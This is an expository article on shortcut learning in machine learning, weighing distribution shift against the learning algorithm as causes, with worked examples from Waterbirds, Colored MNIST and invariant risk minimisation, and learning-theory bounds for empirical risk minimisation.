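# What causes shortcut learning: distribution shift or the learning algorithm

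## Shortcut learning and its two proposed causes

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its predictions on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a well-known thought experiment in which an image classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels stand in deserts. The classifier makes few errors on these photographs but fails on clear pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

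Real systems make the same kind of mistake. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows. The service labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its five most confident labels for either of the two photographs of cows by the sea.

Researchers have offered two kinds of explanation. One attributes shortcut learning to a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. For example, grass was a good guide to cows in the training photographs but not in later ones. The other attributes it to the learning algorithm. The animal's shape was visible in every photograph and would have been enough to identify it, but training still produced a model that used the grass. The two explanations partly answer different questions, although they appear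 to compete.

### Where the term comes from, and how definitions differ

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped various failures under the name "shortcut learning". Parts of the problem already had other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions.

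Their toy example shows why such rules are hard to spot. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing once location no longer indicated the shape. Testing it on new pictures with the original placement could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify those pictures correctly.

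*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a more recent survey, calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. These correlations are either "world-induced", like the link between water and waterbirds, which really do spend more time near water, or "sampling-induced", like a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. The definition doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, so a feature that matches the label in every training example can still be spurious.

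Steinmann and colleagues trace sampling-induced correlations to the difference between the real-world distribution and the distorted one from which a dataset is drawn. Their definition doesn't require a separate test or deployment distribution, but other definitions include a later shift in the data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call features spurious because their link with the label tends to change when real-world data shift. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, go further. They define a spurious feature as one that carries information beyond the core feature during training and carries no such information during deployment. This definition partly settles the question of cause, because it doesn't count a model as having learned a shortcut if the model uses the background when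 the animal's shape already determines the label and the background adds no further information.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field lacks a unified formal definition of shortcut learning. They find three definitions in use, which describe a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails under a shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, or a feature that is brittle under adversarial changes to the input. Two papers may disagree about what causes shortcut learning only because they define it differently.

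### Features, groups and loss

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use for its prediction. In the cow example, the input x is a photograph, and the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but relates to it differently in other settings. The animal's shape is a *stable feature*, whose relation to the label is the same in every setting considered. If the shape determines the label without error, it is a *perfect stable feature*. Many papers write "spurious" for shortcut and "core" or "invariant" for stable.

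Cows on grass and camels on sand form the *majority group*, where the shortcut agrees with the label, while cows on sand and camels on grass form the *minority group*. Researchers often split these further into one group for each combination of label and shortcut value, then report *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Worst-group accuracy can be much lower than average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task was to predict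 hair colour and the shortcut was gender, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Suppose the model outputs a number f(x), positive for cow and negative for camel. The *margin* is the label times the output, y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy or log-loss, depends on the margin m alone in this two-class case:

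loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 3.05 at a margin of −3. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

The *expected loss* is the average of this loss over the whole probability distribution that the examples come from. The *average training loss* is the average over the n examples collected for training. A developer wants a low expected loss but can only compute the training loss. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest average training loss, in the hope that its expected loss will be low too. ERM with cross-entropy, carried out by gradient descent (repeatedly making small changes to the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss), is common enough to call *standard training*.

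The *Bayes-optimal predictor* for a distribution is the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss on it. Under cross-entropy loss, it outputs the true conditional probability of the label given the input, p(y | x). It depends only on the distribution, not on the sample size, network or optimiser.

### Reliance and damage

Why a model relies on a shortcut is one question, and why that reliance does damage is another. The literature often runs them together.

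Reliance on a shortcut is a property of the trained model. One could measure it by swapping the background behind the same cow and seeing how much the output changes. Damage is lost accuracy on a particular dataset, so it depends on the data as well as the model. If a classifier gets 99% of the majority group right and 60% of the minority group, its overall accuracy is about 97% when the majority group makes up 95% of the test set and about 62% when it makes up 5%, even though the model and its reliance on the background are the same.

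Beery and colleagues measured this kind of damage with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Their classifier had an error rate of 19.06% on new images from its training locations and 41.04% on images from new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so they thought it probably did not explain the higher error rate. The comparison alone does not show why the classifier came to depend on the familiar backgrounds.

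Relying on a spurious feature can also be harmless. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that earlier work cannot distinguish benign spurious features from harmful ones because it treats spurious correlations purely as a result of a difference between training and test data.

In ordinary training, test data does not affect the model's parameters, so a later distribution shift can make reliance on a shortcut harmful but cannot cause that reliance. Researchers who explain the reliance by distribution shift therefore need to claim that the shortcut carried useful information in the training distribution that it would not carry elsewhere.

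### Three candidate causes

Shortcut learning requires a correlation in the training data between the shortcut feature and the label. If cows and camels had appeared equally often on grass and on sand, the background would not have helped the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues call such correlations "shortcut opportunities" and argue that they rarely disappear just because a dataset gets bigger. However, a correlation makes a shortcut available without ensuring that the model learns it. Training data contain many correlations, and *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it remains unclear which of them training captures, and how.

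*Distribution shift*, a difference between the distributions that produce the training and test data, is the cause given in most definitions. It takes several forms. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a change in how common each label is from a change in what the inputs for a given label look like. Having more camels in the test set would be a change of the first kind. Having more cows photographed on beaches would be a change of the second kind, which hurts a classifier that relies on grass.

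The other proposed cause is the way the learning algorithm chooses among solutions that fit the training data. A modern network is often *overparameterised*, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, and it can then usually fit every example, including exceptions and noise (*interpolation*). Many different parameter settings do this equally well, and the data alone do not determine which one training will return. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that pipelines that differ only in their random seed can produce predictors that encode different shortcuts. If a mismatch between training and deployment were the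 only cause, one would expect two models trained identically apart from the seed to show the same defects.

### Two ambiguous phrases

Arguments about these causes often depend on whether training and test data share "one data-generating process", the probability rule that produces inputs and labels. The phrase can mean strictly that the training and test distributions are identical, or loosely that the rule from input to label, p(y | x), stays fixed while the mix of groups changes. In the loose sense, for example, a photograph of a cow on a beach is labeled "cow" in both training and test data, however rare such photographs were in training.

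Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the loose sense in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, which argues that the algorithm is at fault. They consider a family of distributions in which a perfect stable feature always determines the label, so p(y | x) never changes. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in their training data and 10% of the time in their test data, so they test their models under a severe shift in the mix of groups. This is consistent with the paper's claim, which is about reliance on the shortcut, because the shifted test set makes that reliance visible. But the statement "there is no shift" needs a qualifier. The damage can also be visible without a new mix, as when Sagawa and colleagues found their 60.0% by breaking test accuracy down by group.

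"The algorithm" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the loss, the optimiser, the architecture or the point at which training stops. All of these contribute to the *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learning algorithm to one solution among several that fit the training data equally well.

The stars and moons example illustrates the role of architecture. Geirhos and colleagues used a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. They also write that the cross-entropy loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

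The optimiser's role is more contested. Geirhos and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, biases networks towards simple functions. This bias might be expected to produce more shortcuts. Li and colleagues conclude from their theoretical model that random batches favour the core feature, while gradient descent on the full training set favours the shortcut. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias. Both findings could hold, since only Li and colleagues compare the two kinds of gradient descent, but the claim that gradient descent causes shortcuts is too broad to test.

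Stopping time can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues applied ERM to Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% after training to convergence but 6.7% when they stopped after a small number of passes through the data. Average accuracy differed much less, at 97.3% after convergence and 93.8% with early stopping.

### The Bayes-optimal test

It helps to ask whether the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution, the best possible predictor given unlimited training data, would use the shortcut. It would if knowing the background still improved its predictions once it had accounted for the animal's shape.

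Sometimes the best predictor on the training distribution uses the shortcut. Suppose that the photographs are blurry, so that the apparent shape points to the right animal only 80% of the time, while the background does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that the two err independently and that cows and camels are equally common. If a picture looks like a cow and has sand behind it, the probability of a cow is 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The best answer is therefore "camel", and a predictor that ignored the sand would do worse on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call failures of this type structural and cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried extra information, since the surgeons may have known things that the image does not show.

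If the best predictor on the training distribution uses the shortcut, standard training meets its objective by producing a model that uses it too. More data from the same source and a better optimiser will only bring the model closer to that predictor. A remedy has to change the data or the objective, as Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation is meant to do with data from several environments.

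Sometimes the Bayes-optimal predictor does not need the shortcut. If shape is a perfect stable feature, a picture that shows a cow's shape shows a cow with probability 1, whatever the background. Puli and colleagues put CelebA and Waterbirds in this class, since hair colour is visible in the face photograph and the bird's body determines what kind of bird it is. The predictor that uses only the stable feature is then optimal on the training distribution and on every other mix of the same groups. A model that relies on the shortcut anyway is not the optimal predictor that standard training is supposed to find. Since the training distribution did not require the shortcut, the explanation must lie in the finite sample, the algorithm, or the two together. Puli and colleagues attribute the shortcut to a preference for large margins that comes with gradient descent on cross-entropy.

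The stars and moons are an awkward case because the minority group is empty. No training picture shows a star in a moon's position. The location rule and the shape rule are both Bayes-optimal on the training distribution, and they differ only on pictures that never occur in it. The best predictor need not use the shortcut, but more data from the same source would never provide evidence against using it.

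Real datasets can also be hard to assign to one cause, because the answer depends on what the input contains, not on the concept behind the label. A cow's shape defines a cow, but a camera-trap frame may show only a blurred flank behind a bush. Beery and colleagues explain that when biologists cannot identify an animal in one frame, they often check a clearer frame from the same sequence, so the label can rely on information missing from the image. The mix of species also differs between camera locations, so for a single unclear frame, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training locations may well use the background.

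For cases in between, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turn the test into a measurement. They generate artificial data from two hidden features, one a shortcut and one a core feature, so that they can calculate the optimal classifier exactly. They then present the trained model with a grid of feature values and score how closely its decisions follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the core feature. The optimal classifier gets a score in the same way, and the difference is what they call shortcut bias:

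bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A positive bias means that a model relies on a shortcut more than is optimal for the training distribution. A model can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut and have zero bias, if that much reliance is optimal.

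## When the shortcut improves prediction in training

The distribution-shift explanation is strongest in cases like the blurry photographs, where the stable feature is noisy (it sometimes indicates the wrong label) and the shortcut adds information the stable feature lacks. Any *consistent* learning algorithm, meaning one whose predictions approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the training sample grows, will then use the shortcut. If the model fails later, it is because the shortcut's relation to the label has changed.

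### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the standard example of this case from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They made each example of their version, Colored MNIST, in three steps:

1. They gave the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
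3. They chose the colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), switched to the other colour with probability p, and coloured the digit.

The value of p depends on the *environment*, a set of data collected under the same conditions. Colored MNIST has two training environments, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and a test environment with p = 0.9.

The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, so it is a stable but noisy feature. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% when the two are pooled equally. In the test environment it agrees only 10% of the time.

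These numbers are enough to work out the best predictor for the pooled training data. As *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) notes, the coloured image carries exactly the same information as the digit's picture together with its colour, so there are only two pieces of evidence to combine. The strength of each is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

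digit: log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.099

colour: log(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.735

The label flip and the colour switch are independent, and the two labels are about equally common, so the log-odds from digit and colour add when both indicate the same label. When they indicate different labels, subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves 0.636 in favour of colour, or a probability of about 65%.

| | Share of training images | Colour is right (training) | Share of test images | Colour is right (test) |
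|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour agree | 67.5% | 94.4% | 30% | 25% |
| Digit and colour disagree | 32.5% | 65.4% | 70% | 3.6% |

The optimal predictor for the training distribution always chooses the label indicated by the colour, and the digit affects only its confidence. It is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images. A predictor that used only the digit would be right on 75% of images in both sets, but its expected cross-entropy loss on the training distribution would be 0.56 instead of 0.35. Standard training minimises this loss, so it favours the predictor that follows the colour.

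When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network on the two training environments with ERM, it reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. The training accuracy is slightly above the theoretical 85%, presumably because the network had fitted some individual training images. The test accuracy is what we would expect if the network followed the digit on about one in nine of the images where digit and colour disagree. The same training on greyscale images gave 73.5% accuracy in training and 73.0% in the test environment. The network could therefore learn the digit, and it relied on colour because colour predicted the label better in training.

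### How strong the shortcut has to be

Li (2026) turns this calculation into a general condition in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*. The model has two features, each either +1 or −1. The stable feature has correlation γ with the label, so it agrees with the label with probability (1 + γ)/2. The shortcut has correlation ρ with the label, which can differ between training and test. Li studies logistic regression (a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss) with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

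The trained classifier follows the shortcut on every conflict once the training correlation ρ_train exceeds γ. Its extra error on a test distribution, compared with using only the stable feature, is then

extra error = (γ − ρ_test) / 2

In Colored MNIST, γ is 0.5, ρ_train is 0.7 and ρ_test is −0.8. The extra error is 0.65, the gap between 75% and 10% accuracy.

In the formula, ρ_train determines whether the classifier adopts the shortcut, and ρ_test determines whether this does any harm. In one simulation, Li set γ to 0.55 and ρ_train to 0.80, then tested the same classifier on two distributions. With ρ_test at −0.30, following the shortcut gives an error of 65%, against 22.5% for the stable feature. With ρ_test at 0.70, the shortcut's error is 15%, so a model that relies on it does better than one that ignores it, even though the correlation is weaker than in training.

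Li also calculates how large a sample this takes. If a learner picks whichever of the two features predicts better on n training examples, it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8). With the Colored MNIST correlations and 1,000 examples, this probability is over 99%.

A shortcut weaker than the stable feature still affects the optimal predictor. If colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time, the best prediction would follow the digit on every image, but its confidence would be 82% when the colour and digit indicated the same label and 67% when they did not. With more than two features, such small contributions can change the predicted label.

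### Confounders, effects of the label, and changes in the inputs alone

Whether the shortcut adds information depends on how the data were generated. In Colored MNIST, the colour is an effect of the label. Researchers call such a feature *anti-causal*, because predicting the label from it means reasoning from effect to cause. A shortcut can also add information because of a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both the shortcut and the label.

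*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Colored MNIST with a confounder, in which the random event that flips the label also influences the colour. Colour alone barely helps predict the label, but colour and digit together indicate whether a flip has occurred. A good predictor for the training data will use this, and will go wrong when the link between colour and flips changes.

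They also made a version with neither structure. They left the labels unflipped, coloured the digits at random, and then selected images so that colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The colour correlation is as strong as in the original, but the digit determines the label. The mix of images changes between environments, but each image's correct label stays the same.

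This is a *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of inputs p(x) that leaves p(y | x) alone. A change in p(y | x) is a *concept shift*. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, show that the total shift, measured as the information that an example carries about whether it belongs to the training or the test data, is exactly the sum of these two parts. They also prove that for every model

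training error + test error ≥ concept shift / (1 − α)

where α is the smaller of the two shares into which the data divide between training and test. Error here means the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones. The reason is simple: one set of predicted probabilities cannot match two different sets of true probabilities. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly must therefore make errors on the test distribution if there is any concept shift, whichever algorithm produced it.

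Under a pure covariate shift, the bound is zero, so it gives no reason to expect failure. A model can still fail under covariate shift when test inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs, because the training data don't determine what it should predict there.

A concept shift can arise even if the label depends only on the stable feature. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes images as generated from core factors, which determine the label's probabilities, and non-core factors such as background. Only the correlation between the two kinds of factor changes between domains. p(y | x) stays fixed if the image shows the core factors clearly, but if the image is blurred, the best guess for the same image changes with the correlation.

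The causal structure of an ordinary image dataset is not obvious. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in a dialogue between two fictional students. One reports the view that recognising digits is anti-causal, because the writer had a digit in mind and the pixels are its effect. The other replies that people label the images by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label. If those people label almost deterministically, p(y | x) is stable and ERM has a good chance of success. This reason to expect stability doesn't apply when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray image.

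### Invariant risk minimisation

If the training objective favours the shortcut, a remedy needs information that the objective does not use. In Colored MNIST, that information is the difference between the two training environments. A red digit has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, while a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both. No algorithm can detect this difference from the pooled data, because an equal mix of the two environments has the same distribution as a single environment in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time.

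Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the standard practice of shuffling data discards information about where the data came from. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but its creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier and removes the evidence about which features are stable across writers.

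Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps the environments separate. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. It then solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

where Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. The sum alone would be ordinary ERM. The constraint requires a representation for which one and the same classifier is optimal in all environments. Colour fails this requirement, because the best confidence for a red digit is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

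The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice the method replaces the constraint with a penalty. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole network as Φ, multiplies its output by a fixed number w = 1, and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means that scaling the output up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A predictor that uses only colour, with the pooled confidence of 85%, has a slope of about +0.087 in the environment where colour agrees 80% of the time, because it is overconfident there, and about −0.087 in the environment where colour agrees 90% of the time. A predictor that uses only the digit, with confidence 75%, has a slope of zero in both. The digit predictor has the higher average loss (0.56 against 0.42), so it beats the colour predictor on this objective only if λ is larger than about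 19.

Minimising the worst error over the training environments would not stop a model from relying on colour in Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this method is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in each training environment, so no weighting of the two environments would favour the digit.

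They also give an example with numerical variables, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has the coefficient 1 in every environment, but the weights in a regression on both variables change with the noise in Y. When the noise has variance 10, the weights are 0.09 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂. When it has variance 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses a similar example to defend the purpose of IRM, on the grounds that searching for an invariant relation recovers the mechanism that generates Y.

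On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where ERM reached 17.1%. The loss of training accuracy is unavoidable. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) make the general point that the optimal invariant predictor differs from the Bayes classifier, because the Bayes classifier uses every informative feature, stable or not.

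### How much the training environments differ

If differences between environments provide the information, larger differences should help. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, claim that they do, even for ERM. They trained models on two versions of Colored MNIST that differ in the colour-switching probabilities of the training environments, and tested the models in the usual reversed environment.

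| Switching probabilities in training | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy | Greyscale model, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

They also measured reliance on colour directly by swapping the colours of the test images. With the similar training environments, the swap changed accuracy in the reversed environment by 56.5 percentage points for ERM and 72.4 for IRM. With the more different environments, the changes were 27.2 and 9.6 points. In a further series with ERM, as they gradually widened the gap between the two switching probabilities, accuracy rose from 28% to 56% in the reversed environment and fell from 84% to 73% in the first training environment.

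The ERM results have a simpler explanation than Zheng and Teng's. Raising the second probability from 0.2 to 0.5 also lowers the pooled agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%, below the digit's 75%. ERM doesn't use the environment labels, and two identical environments with a switching probability of 0.3 would give it the same pooled distribution as 0.1 and 0.5. ERM must therefore have benefited from the weaker average correlation, not from the difference between the environments. Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem, since the datasets with more shift also have a noisier shortcut on average.

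By the two-feature calculation, ERM should reach about 75% accuracy once colour predicts the label less well than the digit does, rather than the observed 49.5%. However, the greyscale model in these experiments reached only about 65% in every environment. The network's reading of the digit predicted the label less well than the digit itself, and no better than the colour.

For IRM, which does use the environment labels, the difference may well matter, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the weaker correlation. A cleaner test would hold the average switching probability at 0.15 and compare, for example, a pair of environments at 0.1 and 0.2 with a pair at 0 and 0.3.

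The theory gives limited support too. Zheng and Teng bound how often a learned predictor is far from the right one, and the bound improves as α, an upper limit on the divergence between training distributions, grows. Nearly identical environments also satisfy a high upper limit, so the bound is not evidence that a larger actual shift helps. The bound also requires at least 2e^α + 1 environments, but the Colored MNIST experiments use only two. Zheng and Teng say they meant these experiments to test the general argument, not the theorems.

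### Objections to invariance methods

Rosenfeld and colleagues raise the main theoretical objection. They analyse IRM with unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a small sample. When the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, IRM with a linear representation finds the optimal invariant predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training loss than the optimal invariant one. Colored MNIST has two environments and one unstable feature, colour, but photographs taken in varied places have far more unstable features than the number of environments anyone is likely to have.

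Their result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the optimal invariant predictor on the training distribution. On test environments far enough from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all inputs, and its accuracy is close to zero when the unstable correlations are reversed. This is possible because the penalty depends only on the model's behaviour where there are training data. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

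Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that their guarantee for the linear case requires a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear and polynomial models with confounders or anti-causal features, IRM gets close to the desired predictor with a finite sample, while ERM remains biased however much data it has. Their proof also requires many environments, and for polynomial models the number grows quickly with the degree.

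Another objection is that IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can behave differently from IRM itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports Colored MNIST experiments in which IRMv1 fails, most clearly when the roles of colour and digit shape are swapped so that colour is the invariant feature. The IRMv1 penalty also vanishes for any model that fits every training example perfectly, whichever features it uses.

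The empirical results are also mixed. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes tests of IRM, run with its creators' code, on another coloured version of MNIST. One used four environments with a fixed colour for each label, and another used two environments that mixed two colours per label in the ratios 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in any of these tests, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. Even on a task close to the original, Zheng and Teng measured 15.2% accuracy for IRM, compared with the 66.9% Arjovsky and colleagues had reported. Tuning may explain part of this difference. Federici and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) in which the success of common methods of this kind depended heavily on how their settings were chosen, and carefully tuned ERM was hard to beat.

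Ahuja and colleagues reply that ERM and IRM should tie on many benchmarks. If people labelled the images by looking at them, the shift between environments may be purely a covariate shift, and then the target predictor is the same for both methods. In their experiments, the two methods performed similarly on the version of Colored MNIST in which the digit determines the label, and IRM did better on the versions with confounders or anti-causal colour, for training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images. But IRM's advantage was not always useful, since its error on the confounded version was 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for random guessing.

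Federici and colleagues used their own variants of Colored MNIST to compare IRM's criterion, a stable relation from features to label, with alternatives such as requiring the features to have the same distribution in all environments. No criterion worked for every data-generating process. IRM's criterion can fail, for example, when the environment directly affects how common each label is. Developers therefore have to choose a method based on how the data arose, which they may not know.

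These objections weaken the case for IRM as a remedy, but not the diagnosis behind it. The Colored MNIST calculation shows that ERM should follow the colour, whether or not any method can reliably prevent this.

### When the stable feature determines the label

The explanation depends on noise in the stable feature. If Arjovsky and colleagues had left the labels unflipped, the digit would be right every time, its log-odds would be infinite, and no evidence from colour could outweigh it. They accept this limit in their dialogue, where one student says that ERM is especially useful when some available predictor has zero error, although finding it may take data from many environments.

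Li's model gives the same result for a simple classifier. When the data contain a perfect stable feature and an imperfectly correlated shortcut, ridge-penalised logistic regression gives the shortcut a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the stable feature's. The classifier therefore makes no errors on any test distribution in the model, even one where the shortcut is reversed. Some use of the shortcut still lowers cross-entropy loss, although the classifier does not need it to classify correctly, and the shortcut's weight reduces the margin on examples where the shortcut is wrong.

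Trained networks do make errors in this situation, including on Waterbirds if Puli and colleagues are right to place it in this class. The shortcut's benefit in the training distribution cannot explain those errors.

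## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees, and how sample size matters

Those errors may have occurred because the training sample was too small, which can make a bad rule look good. Learning theory gives conditions under which more data solves this problem. But its guarantees concern average error, and a model with a low average error can still fail on much of the minority group.

### Uniform convergence

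Suppose a learning algorithm chooses from a fixed set of models, called the *hypothesis class*. For a single model chosen in advance, the training error approaches the true error (the error rate over the whole distribution) as the sample grows. But ERM uses the sample to choose its model, and in a large class some models will fit the sample well by luck. The theory therefore requires the training error to be close to the true error for every model in the class at once.

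*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls a training sample ε-representative if, for every model in the class, the error on the sample differs from the expected error on the underlying distribution by less than ε. A class has the *uniform convergence* property if large enough samples are very likely to be ε-representative, whatever distribution they come from.

This property leads directly to a guarantee for ERM. Write R for the true error, R̂ for the training error, ĥ for the model that ERM picks and h* for the best model in the class. If R and R̂ differ by at most ε/2 for every model, then

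R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε

The middle step holds because no model has a lower training error than ĥ. The *excess error*, R(ĥ) − R(h*), is therefore at most ε. For a class with a finite number |H| of models, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of training examples n satisfies

n ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem that ERM is consistent for a class if and only if the class has the uniform convergence property.

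The guarantee improves when some model in the class makes no errors at all, as a model that uses a perfect stable feature would. The textbook proof by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, is short. ERM now picks a model with no training errors. A model whose true error exceeds ε classifies n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that any such model in the class does so is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εn), and this is below δ when

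n ≥ log(|H|/δ) / ε

The required sample size now grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For a class of one million models, with ε and δ both at 1%, the general bound requires about 382,000 examples and the error-free bound about 1,840. The second bound applies to every model in the class that classifies all the training examples correctly, regardless of how the algorithm found it.

Neither bound is much use for a modern network. A network with one million 32-bit parameters belongs to a class of 2^32,000,000 models, so the error-free bound requires about 2.2 billion examples to guarantee an error of at most 1%. Refined versions replace log|H| with other measures of complexity, but they must still hold for the worst possible distribution. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that worst-case rates describe only the upper envelope of all learning curves, and that experiments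 have found much faster learning.

### What a low average error permits

The true error in these bounds is a single average over the distribution. If the minority group makes up a fraction a of the data and the overall error is e, then

e = a · (minority error) + (1 − a) · (majority error)

The minority error is highest when the model makes all its mistakes on the minority group. If the overall error is e and the minority group is a fraction a of the data, the minority error is then e/a. For example, with an overall error of 1% and a minority group of 5%, the minority error can be as high as 20%.

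Waterbirds shows how weak this limit can be. Its smallest group makes up about 1.2% of the training images, so on data with the same mix, a model could misclassify every image in that group and still have an average error of 2.7%.

Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% on a minority group that makes up 5% of the data requires an overall error of at most 0.05%. In the example with one million models, this raises the error-free bound from about 1,840 examples to about 36,800.

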